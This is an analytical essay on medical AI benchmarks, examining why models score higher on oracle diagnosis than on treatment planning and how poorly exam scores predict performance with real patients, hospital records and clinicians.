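The two scores, 30.65% and 94.59%, are therefore not evidence that AI treatment planning became three times as accurate in a year. Qiu and colleagues published all their models' answers, so researchers could measure the effect of the new marking by having the new judges score the old answers.

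### Marking against a list of acceptable answers

To allow for several right answers, Goh and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric listing the points an answer could earn. For each of five cases, a panel of two generalists, two specialists and a member of the research team revised the rubric until they agreed on it. Any answer the panel considered reasonable earned points. Blinded doctors then graded the answers.

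In this randomised trial, published in 2025 in *Nature Medicine*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about the cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references.

| Type of question | Doctors with GPT-4 | Doctors without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | 62.9% | 53.8% |
| Diagnostic decisions | 56.8% | 45.8% |
| Management decisions | 40.5% | 33.4% |
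| All questions | 43.0% | 35.7% |

GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The advantage for the doctors who used GPT-4 is statistically reliable, but GPT-4's own lead over the unassisted doctors could be due to chance, because it is based on only 25 answers.

Qualified doctors scored 35.7% on a test designed to accept many answers. Goh and colleagues warn against reading these scores as pass marks. The rubric covers everything a thorough answer might mention, and a good doctor may treat the patient well without mentioning most of it. The 35.7% is the share of available points that doctors earned, so it is not directly comparable to the 30.65% from MedR-Bench, which is the share of plans that a judge accepted.

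Rubrics have the opposite weakness to MedR-Bench's marking. The trial did not deduct points for wrong answers, so anyone who listed more options had more chances to score. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's long answers may have raised scores for this reason.

The same weakness may affect a much higher score from 2026. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, lists a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 scored 89% on management reasoning and doctors scored 34%. The doctors' figure is probably the unassisted group's median of 34.4% from the earlier trial. If so, o1 earned about twice as many points as GPT-4 on the same cases, and its answers were much more complete. But a rubric without penalties does not measure how many harmful suggestions those answers included.

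*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) penalizes a model for recommending harmful actions and for leaving out important ones. It uses 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and lists 4,249 possible actions across them, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Specialists rated each action by weighing its benefit against its harm. The lists also mark acceptable alternatives, and a model can choose any of them.

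Across 20 language models and four clinical search tools, following the advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing carried that potential in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which would count only as missed points under a rubric without penalties. The patients and models differ from those in MedR-Bench, so we can't tell from these rates how many of its rejected plans were dangerous. But the rates do show that researchers can measure harmful advice separately from disagreement with one doctor's plan.

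### Doctors as graders

Doctors can also grade a whole plan without comparing it to a fixed answer. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), Google's medical system AMIE and 21 primary care doctors held text consultations with actors playing patients in 100 scenarios, each covering several visits. According to Google, specialists who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated it equal to the doctors on management overall, and better on precision and agreement with guidelines. According to the *Nature Medicine* commentary, 95% of AMIE's first-visit plans were rated appropriate, compared with 72% of the doctors'.

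The format favoured AMIE because the doctors were not used to consulting by text, and because the researchers built the scenarios around decisions that British clinical guidelines discuss. AMIE could check hundreds of pages of such guidance. Graders are more likely to agree on a plan when a guideline covers the decision than when the patient has an unusual disease from a case report.

AMIE did less well against doctors in a real clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had it interview 100 patients by text before their urgent care appointments in Boston. Clinicians then graded its plans and the doctors' plans without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, although a study of this size could miss a modest one. The doctors' plans were more practical and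 more cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the doctors could examine the patients in person and knew how the clinic worked.

AMIE had to diagnose the actors itself and still received a 95% rating, whereas the MedR-Bench models were given the diagnosis and scored about 30%. The systems, patients and graders all differed, but the contrast shows that supplying a diagnosis does not by itself produce exam-like scores. An exam question about treatment also lists the correct treatment, and its writer tries to exclude any other that a sensible doctor might defend.

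## Does oracle diagnosis resemble a multiple-choice exam?

In their March 2025 preprint, Qiu and colleagues suggest that their models likely did better at oracle diagnosis than at choosing tests and treatments because oracle diagnosis closely resembles exam-style question sets such as MedQA and MedMCQA, which "have been widely optimized". The five models named the disease in 84% to 90% of the oracle cases. But they requested fewer than half of the recorded tests when they had to ask for them, and chose an accepted treatment at most 31% of the time.

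The word "likely" marks this as a conjecture, and the researchers ran no experiment to test it. The sentence also needs some interpretation, because a likeness between diagnosis cases and exams cannot make a model worse at planning treatment. They presumably mean that practice on exams has raised diagnosis scores, while nothing comparable has raised the others. The argument then has four steps:

1. Oracle diagnosis cases resemble exam questions.
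2. Developers have optimised models on exam questions.
3. The resulting skill carries over to oracle diagnosis.
4. That skill explains why models score higher on diagnosis than on ordering tests or planning treatment.

The conclusion may not follow even if the rest of the argument is right, because exam practice might raise diagnosis scores by only a point or two. That would explain almost none of the 59-point gap between DeepSeek-R1's diagnosis and treatment scores.

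### An exam question and an oracle case

One of the oracle cases published by Qiu and colleagues describes a 21-year-old Mexican man who injured his right eye playing soccer. He has had blurred vision since childhood. He has a long face, down-slanting eyes, a high-arched palate, crowded teeth and a curved spine. An eye examination shows that both lenses have slipped out of place, and genetic tests identify two harmful variants of the ASPH gene. The answer is Traboulsi syndrome, an inherited disorder that causes these facial features and displaced lenses.

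The case has a lot in common with the MedQA question about the man with painful urination:

| Feature | MedQA question (chlamydia) | Oracle case (Traboulsi syndrome) |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Everything needed, in one description | Every test result in the summary, in words |
| Who selected them | An exam writer | The patient's doctors, then GPT-4o |
| Task | Name the most likely cause | Name the disease |
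| Correct answer | One, fixed in advance | One, taken from the case report |
| Answer options | Four | None |
| Marking | A program compares letters | GPT-4o compares diagnoses |
| Public exposure | Online since 2020 or earlier | Published after July 2024 |

Oracle diagnosis strongly resembles a multiple-choice exam in the first four rows. In both, the reader can interpret the information without looking for more, and knows that a single answer exists. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) classifies clinical tests by the background information they supply and the type of question they contain. Oracle diagnosis is close to MedQA in the information supplied but differs in the type of question.

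The comparison works much less well for MedMCQA, the other set that Qiu and colleagues cite, because a typical MedMCQA question tests a single fact and has no patient to diagnose. MedMCQA questions are also much shorter. According to *DiagnosisArena* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the average MedR-Bench case is about six times as long as the average MedMCQA question, but only about one and a half times as long as the average MedQA question.

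An exam writer can invent a patient whose findings all fit the diagnosis, while a case report describes a real person, whose findings may not. But a published case is tidier than a hospital record. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) criticises earlier tests of rare-disease diagnosis for relying on idealised case studies. It instead uses hospital notes for 145 patients, with four medical annotators confirming the rare diseases, and reports that current models did poorly. Oracle diagnosis therefore lies between an exam question and a hospital record, probably nearer the exam question.

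### The missing options

In the Traboulsi case, OpenAI's o3-mini correctly identified ASPH as the responsible gene but gave the diagnosis as "Asperger syndrome", a form of autism with no established link to that gene. The similarity between the names seems to have caused the error. This mistake would be almost impossible on a multiple-choice exam. An examiner would more likely list Traboulsi syndrome beside other disorders that displace the lens, such as Marfan syndrome, than beside Asperger syndrome. From that list, o3-mini would probably have chosen correctly.

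Models score much lower on exam questions when researchers remove the answer options, and Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap on long, complete case reports. They used 1,113 cases from ten leading medical journals, and each case included the history, examination and test results. OpenAI's o1 correctly diagnosed 31.09% of the cases without answer options. Its score rose to 61.90% when it could choose between the correct diagnosis and three wrong ones, which the researchers took mainly from partly correct answers by o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

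Guessing accounts for some of that rise. The earlier correction for four-option questions lowers 61.90% to about 49%, which is still 18 points above the open-ended score. That gain is large, especially since many of the wrong options were answers that o1 itself had found plausible.

Baichuan-M1, the medical model that Qiu and colleagues also tested, rose from under 10% to 58.31%. This jump is much harder to interpret because Zhu and colleagues had used Baichuan-M1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o to remove easy cases, discarding any that at least one of the three diagnosed correctly in either of two attempts. Baichuan-M1 had therefore already failed every remaining case twice, so a low open-ended score was almost guaranteed.

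Oracle diagnosis offers no answer options, which weakens the claim that it closely resembles a multiple-choice exam. It resembles the vignette part of an exam question. A model that has learned to eliminate wrong options, or to notice which one is the most detailed, cannot use those skills in an oracle case.

### Public exposure

MedR-Bench's cases have also been public for less time than the exam sets, and at least two of the five models finished training too early to have memorised them. This rules out memorisation, the simplest way that optimisation could have raised those models' scores. The researchers' argument could still hold, because it requires only that models acquired a general skill from exams.

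Older case reports offer less protection against memorisation. Zhu and colleagues looked for signs of it in 690 journal cases from 2022 to 2024. Most models scored about the same on cases from each year, but Baichuan-M1 did slightly worse on those from 2024, which suggests that some earlier reports had leaked into its training data.

The finished set of 1,113 cases showed no clear trend over a decade. This second check is weak evidence for the three models used to filter the set, since the filter would have removed any case they had memorised well enough to answer.

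### Whether exam skill carries over

Developers have optimised some models for medical exams by training on exam questions and by tuning prompts and methods. Qiu and colleagues do not show how much the developers of their five models did this, or report how the models scored on MedQA.

*Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 answered 93 of 100 MedQA questions correctly. Its score on oracle diagnosis was 89.76%. We would expect similar scores if exam skill carries over, but a model that knows a lot of medicine could also do well on both tests without special practice for either.

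A better check is to test the same model on other cases with MedR-Bench's exam-like features. If complete, carefully selected cases let a model use its exam skill, it should do well on these too. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides such cases. Like MedR-Bench, its test set uses open-access case reports rewritten by a language model and asks for one diagnosis without options. DeepSeek-R1 named the right disease in only 32.0% of the 897 cases on a single attempt.

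The two sets of cases differ mainly in how the researchers prepared them. Wu and colleagues had a model rewrite each report and told it to cut the text off before it gave away the diagnosis. They kept only reports that discussed at least two plausible alternatives, and for the test set they chose those that required the most reasoning from several findings. They also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, while MedR-Bench used GPT-4o.

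The low score does not seem to come from removing too much from the reports. Four physicians reviewed 100 of the rewritten cases, and in 92% of their assessments they judged that the diagnosis was faithful to the report and could reasonably be inferred from the text. Memorisation cannot explain the difference either. Most of the reports are older than those in MedR-Bench, so DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to have seen them in training.

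The comparison shows that a complete, well-organised case with one answer is not enough to produce exam-like scores. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy differed by almost 58 points between the two tests, even though its exam skill was the same in both. The harder selection of cases and the cut-off probably each explain part of that difference, but the study does not measure their effects separately.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether practice on one kind of case improves performance on another. They trained three small models on doctors' reasoning from about 13,000 case reports, then tested them on their own cases and on 302 hospital cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). No NEJM case was in the training data. These are the scores on a single attempt:

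| Model | Their own cases, before | After | NEJM cases, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1% | 27.8% | 7.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.4% | 24.9% | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| MedReason-8B | 24.8% | 30.3% | 16.9% | 17.9% |

Llama gained 11.7 points on cases like those it had trained on and 9.9 points on the NEJM cases, so most of its improvement carried over. MedReason-8B gained only 1 point on the NEJM cases, which could easily be chance. But MedReason-8B is a version of Llama that other researchers had already trained on machine-written medical reasoning, and it started nearly 10 points ahead of Llama on the NEJM cases. That earlier training may have already taught it much of what carries over to new cases.

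These results make it plausible that skill carries over from exams to oracle diagnosis, but they are not direct evidence, because the models trained on open-ended cases. Exam questions are less similar to oracle diagnosis than those cases are, and some of what models learn from them is useful only when there are options to choose from.

### Why treatment scores do not fit

The treatment results pose a problem for the researchers' explanation. In the treatment setting, a model also receives a complete case that someone else has selected and organised, plus the diagnosis. MedQA includes questions about treatment choice, so developers who optimised for MedQA also optimised for those. If completeness and exam practice produced the high diagnosis scores, they should have raised the treatment scores too.

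Qiu and colleagues could reply that an exam question about treatment has one short answer, whereas a treatment plan in MedR-Bench may combine several drugs, an operation and follow-up. That is true, but it changes the explanation for the low scores, which would then come from the kind of answer the test requires and how the judge marks it.

Baichuan-M1's results are also weak evidence against the claim. It is the only medical model of the five, so it might be expected to benefit most from exam practice, but it had the second-lowest score on oracle diagnosis and the highest on treatment. The evidence is weak because the differences are small and Baichuan-M1 is also the smallest model.

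The argument is more convincing for test ordering, where exam practice differs from the task. A model that has learned from finished vignettes has had little practice deciding what is missing. The researchers' analysis of the models' reasoning fits this idea. When o3-mini had to diagnose after requesting tests once, GPT-4o judged 83% of its useful reasoning steps to be factually correct, compared with 95% in the oracle condition. DeepSeek-R1's figure fell from 95% to 87%, but QwQ-32B's rose from 84% to 88%. The researchers suggest that missing results lead models to invent things. Models accustomed to complete cases might do this more, but so might any model that has to guess.

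### More evidence helps anyone

A simpler explanation for part of the high oracle score is that a diagnostician should do better with all the test results than with only some, even without exam practice. On the same MedR-Bench patients, DeepSeek-R1 scored 18 points higher with every result than after one round of requests, and the extra information could explain that gain.

Other tests show similar gains from fuller information. Chen and colleagues (not the group behind MedBullets) report that on RareArena, a large set of rare-disease cases from published reports, GPT-4o's first answer was right in 33.1% of cases on one task and 64.2% on the other. *Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset* describes the two tasks as screening and confirmation. The names suggest that the confirmation cases include more of the results that settle a diagnosis, but the tasks may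 also differ in other ways.

Doctors probably benefit in the same way. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by the blogger allenlimd, discusses an experiment from the *Science* study that found o1 far outscored doctors on management. In the experiment, a model and two attending physicians diagnosed the same emergency patients at different stages. At triage, the model scored 67% and the physicians scored 50% to 55%. By admission, when they had the full set of results, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The physicians may have gained more than the model from the extra information, but a difference can also lose significance because the sample is small.

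If doctors improve as much as models do when given every finding, the improvement is evidence of the findings' value and very weak evidence about how developers trained the models. Qiu and colleagues did not give their cases to doctors, so they cannot make this comparison.

### A result that names the disease

Some oracle cases may be easy because one finding almost gives the answer. All three diagnosis cases that Qiu and colleagues print contain such a finding. For example, the infant with the adrenal disorder has a mutation in the StAR gene, and the man with displaced lenses has variants in the ASPH gene.

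The third case goes further, because the summary that the models received in the oracle condition states the correct diagnosis. A 40-year-old woman has a painless, slowly growing lump on her vulva, which her surgeons remove and send for examination under a microscope. The summary reports the result as "Diagnosis confirmed as vulval leiomyoma", a benign tumour of smooth muscle. Both models whose answers the researchers print got it right, which required only reading the summary to the end.

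A multiple-choice exam helps the test-taker by listing options, but an exam writer who wants to test reasoning would not normally put the answer in the question itself. An oracle case that includes the answer in its text is in this respect easier than a MedQA question, even though it offers no options.

Three cases chosen as illustrations cannot show how often this happens in the other 954. The researchers did not instruct GPT-4o to avoid revealing the disease, which makes it more likely. DeepSeek-R1 scored much lower, at 32.0%, on the case reports that Wu and colleagues cut off before the answer, which also fits this explanation. That score is close to the 30.51% it got on treatment in MedR-Bench. How researchers prepare a case report may therefore affect the score about as much as whether they ask for a diagnosis or a treatment.

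The labels in MedR-Bench make it hard to check whether the models' slightly higher oracle scores on rare diseases support this explanation. They mark both the Traboulsi case and the infant's adrenal disorder as common, although both are rare. Comparing the "rare" cases with the rest therefore does not cleanly separate patients who had a decisive genetic test from those who did not.

### Different ways of scoring

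The diagnosis and treatment scores are percentages of patients, whereas the test-ordering score is the average percentage of recorded tests that the model requested. A test-ordering score of 44% therefore does not mean that the model investigated 44% of patients adequately.

The infant's case shows how far these measures can diverge. In the one-turn condition, both DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini asked for electrolytes, hormone levels, an ultrasound and a genetic test, and neither asked for the brain MRI. GPT-4o scored DeepSeek-R1 at 80% and o3-mini at 40% for covering the recorded tests. That difference is hard to justify from the requests, although o3-mini named the wrong gene. Both models then diagnosed the infant correctly and scored 100%.

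On this patient, o3-mini scored 60 points higher on diagnosis than on ordering tests. The gap arises because a model can reach the right diagnosis without ordering every test the doctors ordered, and exam practice plays no part in it.

Scoring does not explain the 18 points that DeepSeek-R1 gained from complete results, since the same judge marked both answers in the same way. It may well explain the gap between diagnosis and treatment, because a disease usually has one accepted name, while a patient may have several acceptable treatments.

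### An experiment to separate the explanations

Qiu and colleagues varied only how much information the models had. To test their explanation, researchers would also need to vary the answer options and the models' exposure to exams. Johri and colleagues varied both the information and the answer options in CRAFT-MD, and found that removing the options and replacing the vignette with a conversation each lowered GPT-4's score substantially. Nobody has tested the part of the argument about exposure to exams.

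Researchers could vary exam practice by training two copies of the same open model, one on exam questions from MedQA and MedMCQA and the other on the same amount of medical text covering the same topics but containing no questions. Any difference between the copies would then come mostly from exam practice.

Both copies would diagnose the same new patients, whose cases nobody had published. Each case would appear with four options and without any, and with three amounts of information:

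- every recorded finding
- every finding except the one that comes closest to naming the disease
- the history and examination only, with test results available on request.

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions. The models would also be given the diagnosis and plan treatment for the same patients, and doctors would do all the tasks for comparison. A panel of specialists would mark diagnoses and treatments against lists of acceptable answers. A separate batch of old, widely copied case reports would show how much models gain from recognising a case.

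The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Exam practice carries over | The exam-trained copy leads on complete cases, even without options, and its lead shrinks when it has to request tests |
| More evidence helps anyone | Both copies and the doctors improve by similar amounts when they receive all the findings |
| One result names the disease | Scores fall sharply without that result, and much less when researchers remove a different test |
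| Scoring differs | The gap between diagnosis and treatment shrinks when the panel marks both, for doctors as well as models |

If the exam-trained copy does better only when it can see the options, it has learned how to take multiple-choice tests, a skill that does not carry over to oracle diagnosis.

The main test of the researchers' claim is a difference between two differences. Let *E* be the accuracy of the exam-trained copy and *T* that of the copy trained on text, both without options. The extra benefit of exam practice on complete cases is

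(*E*complete − *T*complete) − (*E*requested − *T*requested).

Suppose the exam-trained copy scores 80% on complete cases and 50% when it has to request tests, while the other copy scores 70% and 48%. Exam practice then adds 10 points on complete cases and 2 points when the model has to request tests, a difference of 8 points. With as many diagnosis cases as MedR-Bench has, the margin of error on that difference would be about 6 points, and probably less because every condition uses the same patients. A difference of 8 points would support the claim that exam skill carries over, but it would explain only a small part of a 59-point gap.

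Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the experiment would show how much each contributes. Training two copies of a small model is feasible, since Wu and colleagues trained three on eight graphics processors.

An easier check requires no training. Qiu and colleagues have released their cases and the models' answers, so anyone could search each of the 957 summaries for the name of the disease, remove the sentences that reveal the diagnosis, and run the oracle test again.

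## How well exam scores predict work with patients, records and clinicians

Suppose one model scores 95% on MedQA and another scores 85%. A hospital might conclude that the first model will do better clinical work, that it will be right for roughly 95% of patients, or that it is as competent as a doctor who scores 95%. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. For example, the scores could rank the models correctly even if both make far more mistakes with patients than on the exam.

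### Choosing the better model

Warner and colleagues ranked twelve models on both parts of Medmarks, their suite of medical tests. One part is mainly multiple-choice sets, plus other tasks that a program can mark. The other has open-ended tasks, including MedR-Bench cases, and model judges mark the answers.

| Model | Rank, mainly multiple choice | Rank, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 8 |
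| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6 | 5 |
| Baichuan M3 (medical model) | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 9 | 11 |
| Baichuan M2 (medical model) | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11 | 10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12 | 12 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.55, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With only twelve models, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.85. The multiple-choice part did identify weak models, since three of its bottom four also took the last three places on open-ended tasks. But among the top eight models on multiple choice, the two rankings were almost unrelated.

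The choice of judges may explain some of the changes in rank. Small OpenAI models helped grade every open-ended task, and OpenAI models took three of the top four places. But a Google model was the second judge on many of them, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro still fell from first to eighth.

Training can also improve a model's open-ended answers without improving its exam results. Baichuan M3 is a version of Qwen3 235B with further medical training. On the multiple-choice part, Baichuan M3 won 59.8% of its comparisons with other models and Qwen3 won 60.3%. On open-ended tasks, Baichuan M3 won 56.8% and Qwen3 won 51.6%.

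Questions that doctors ask during their work are closer to clinical use than exam questions are. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools built for clinicians. The general models did better on a mixture of MedQA questions and HealthBench conversations. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature Medicine* released with the final paper, one referee objected that the models might have seen both public sets in training. The referee also pointed out that an OpenAI model had marked the answers to HealthBench, OpenAI's own test, and that no doctor had judged any of the answers.

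The researchers then added 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into an in-house version of GPT during routine care. Twelve doctors rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52, while Google's AI Overview averaged 3.27, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. All twelve doctors preferred the general models to the clinical tools, and the general models had also done better on the exam questions. The ratings did not reliably separate the systems within each group, and no system produced significantly more harmful content than the others.

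The clinicians had written their questions for a general chatbot, which may have favoured the general models. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, suggests that doctors may also prefer the general models' more fluent writing (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its system to build a competitor. The senior author stands by the study. A later preprint found OpenEvidence ahead of the general models, but the company had helped collect the data and paid the doctors who rated the answers.

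OpenEvidence also illustrates why a hospital should compare models only on the same exam under the same conditions. In 2025 the company announced that its system had scored 100% on the USMLE, as Kucharski recalls in *Benchmark bickering*. On Spain's 2026 exam for medical specialists, independent researchers found that OpenEvidence scored 82.6% on the questions they gave it, and GPT-5.2 scored 99.5% on the whole exam. These independent scores point the same way as the NYU doctors' ratings, while the company's score would have suggested that no system could be better.

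Results from hospital records give less support to exam scores as a predictor. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) took MedQA questions whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis and matched each one with ten notes by doctors at a large academic hospital. Each note had the same drug or diagnosis in its assessment and plan. The paper then tested whether a model could make the same decision from the notes. The last column below is a rough calculation from the other three.

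| Model | MedQA | Matched hospital cases | Hospital cases, if MedQA answer was right | Hospital cases, if MedQA answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

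Alaa and colleagues call the relationship between the first two columns modest, but across these seven models the correlation is about zero (−0.06). Leaving out GPT-4, which often gave no answer when it read the hospital notes, raises the correlation only to 0.18. Seven models are too few to prove that MedQA can't rank models, and all of them are now old. But the comparison shows that the model with the best exam score may be far from the best at reading records.

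### How far performance falls

All seven models scored lower on the hospital cases than on MedQA, by 6 to 43 points and 25 on average. The drop comes partly from the lack of answer options and probably also from the notes, which mention many more medical concepts than a MedQA question and include a lot that is irrelevant to the decision.

Exam answers still had some predictive value. On average, the models got about 45% of the hospital cases right when they had answered the matching MedQA question correctly, and about 23% when they had not. Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct MedQA answer does not strongly predict success with similar patients, because the 45% is not much higher than the models' overall accuracy on the hospital cases. That comparison understates the relationship, because the overall accuracy includes the same successes. Compared with the 23%, a correct answer roughly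 doubled the chance of being right about a patient, though the models were still wrong more than half the time. Some of this link may exist because common diseases are easier both on the exam and in the notes.

Reviews of many tests find that models score lower on tasks that resemble clinical practice than on tests of knowledge. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, collected 39 medical test sets and classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and 3 as mixtures. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on the practice tests. Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are a misleading sign of readiness for clinical use.

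A hospital cannot use these ranges to work out how many points to subtract from an exam score, because they come from different models doing different tasks and the percentages measure different things. The lowest practice score, 45.8%, comes from DiagnosisArena, whose designers removed the cases that were easy for models. The 60% on HealthBench is a share of the points available for good advice, so it doesn't mean that 40% of the answers were wrong. The 69.7% on MedAgentBench is the share of tasks that a model completed in an electronic records system. Designers of practice tests may also have made them hard on purpose because the older exams had become too easy.

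A larger test on clinical records had similar results. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* reports that the BRIDGE project ran 95 models on 87 tasks, from triage to billing, in nine languages and found even the strongest models unreliable. Testing the same models on many tasks avoids one weakness of the review by Gong and colleagues, but it does not show whether the models with the best exam scores were the most reliable.

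### When a person has to use the model

A model that can produce the right answer may still fail to help the person asking. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read descriptions of an imagined illness, such as a sudden severe headache, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their decision. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

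When given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one than the groups with a chatbot. Most participants in every group chose the wrong course of action, and the error rates were similar across groups.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, about 26 percentage points less often than when they saw the full description. Participants often left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the participant never supplied the rest. Participants' final answers then included a relevant condition at least 34 percentage points less often than the conversations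 did. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions, about a third of them correct, and participants were poor at telling which were correct.

The models could also be inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

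Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions to see whether an exam could have predicted these results. The models usually passed, but their scores had little relation to how well participants did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while participants using that model scored below 20%.

Those extreme pairs are uncertain because MedQA supplied only 6 questions about tinnitus and 10 about subarachnoid haemorrhage. One more correct answer could raise a score by 10 to 17 points, and noise that large weakens any correlation. The comparison also concerns topics more than models, since the researchers had too few models (three) to test whether chatbots with higher exam scores are more useful. The size of the losses in the conversations is firmer evidence. The models could solve the cases alone,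 so more medical knowledge would have done little to prevent those losses.

Simulations in which GPT-4o played the patient did not predict the participants' results well either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. For a given model and illness, they also tended to choose the right level of care in all ten attempts or in none, whereas real people varied. Tests that use simulated patients to measure how well a model gathers information may therefore miss some of the ways real conversations fail.

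The participants were not ill themselves, and the models date from 2024. Newer models might ask better questions or give clearer advice. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people would get better results with them.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a capable model. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of an earlier trial with six diagnostic cases. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, doctors who could use it scored 76%, and doctors with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 did help doctors in the management trial by Goh and colleagues. GPT-4's performance on its own would not have predicted either result.

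### Whether a score means the same for a model as for a doctor

A doctor's exam score gives some indication of how they would answer questions that weren't on the exam. Someone who can answer the hard questions can usually answer the easy ones, and examiners know from long experience what kind of doctor tends to get a given mark. If the questions that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for doctors, a model with the same score may have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses.

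In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude models on Spain's January 2026 exams for specialist training places in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They used twelve configurations, varying the prompt and how much GPT-5.2 reasoned. The best configuration answered 94.8% of the 839 questions correctly. On the medicine exam, it missed one of 203 questions, while the average candidate scored 65.3%.

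For each question, the researchers compared the share of candidates who got it right with the share of model configurations that did. The rank correlation was 0.40, so questions that were hard for people tended to be harder for models too. But on 147 questions, all twelve configurations were right while fewer than half of the candidates were.

Part of the explanation is that the models were so accurate. All twelve configurations were correct on 81% of the questions, so those questions cannot show which ones the models found harder. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated models that found the same questions hard as people do but did better on all of them. The simulation gave a correlation of 0.63 and about 51 questions that were hard for people but that every model answered correctly. The real correlation was clearly lower and the real number of such questions nearly three times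 as high, so a uniform advantage alone does not explain the pattern.

One plausible reason is that rare facts are hard for a person to remember but may be easy for a model that has read about them many times. If so, success on the hardest questions is weaker evidence of how well a model handles everything else than of how well a doctor does.

Other results from the same exams make the models look less strange. On every question that at least 80% of candidates got right, at least half of the configurations were also right, though the simulation also predicted this. When the models were wrong, they chose the candidates' most common wrong answer 63.7% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected if they chose wrong answers in the same proportions as people. Superficial clues, such as option length, were enough to answer 34.4% of the questions, compared with 25% for guessing, but the models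 did not clearly do better on those questions.

The study has no data on clinical work, so it cannot show how well the models would perform in a clinic. The researchers also ran each configuration only once. Their funder, Healthcademia, runs a medical chatbot, which they left out of the main analysis.

Examiners developed the USMLE over decades by observing people, and researchers have studied how doctors' scores relate to their later careers. Alaa and colleagues argue more generally that none of this work shows what a score means for a language model. They compare medical question sets with the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire that measures the severity of depression. Psychologists compared its scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses instead of accepting it just because the questions seemed sensible. They also checked whether it covered all the recognised symptoms and found that it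 left out agitation.

We can check MedQA the same way, by testing whether its scores predict decisions about real patients and whether its questions cover the work doctors do. Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA with hospital notes and found that it has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. This also matters for MedR-Bench, because a developer who uses MedQA to guide training will get more feedback about diagnosis than about treatment.

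Co-author Inioluwa Deborah Raji is concerned about hospitals relying on such tests. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, she argues that a test that misrepresents the task can hide failures that appear only once a system is in use, and can make people overconfident about deploying it. She recommends asking clinicians how they really work and collecting the questions people ask a system in pilot projects. The NYU questions are an example of that approach.

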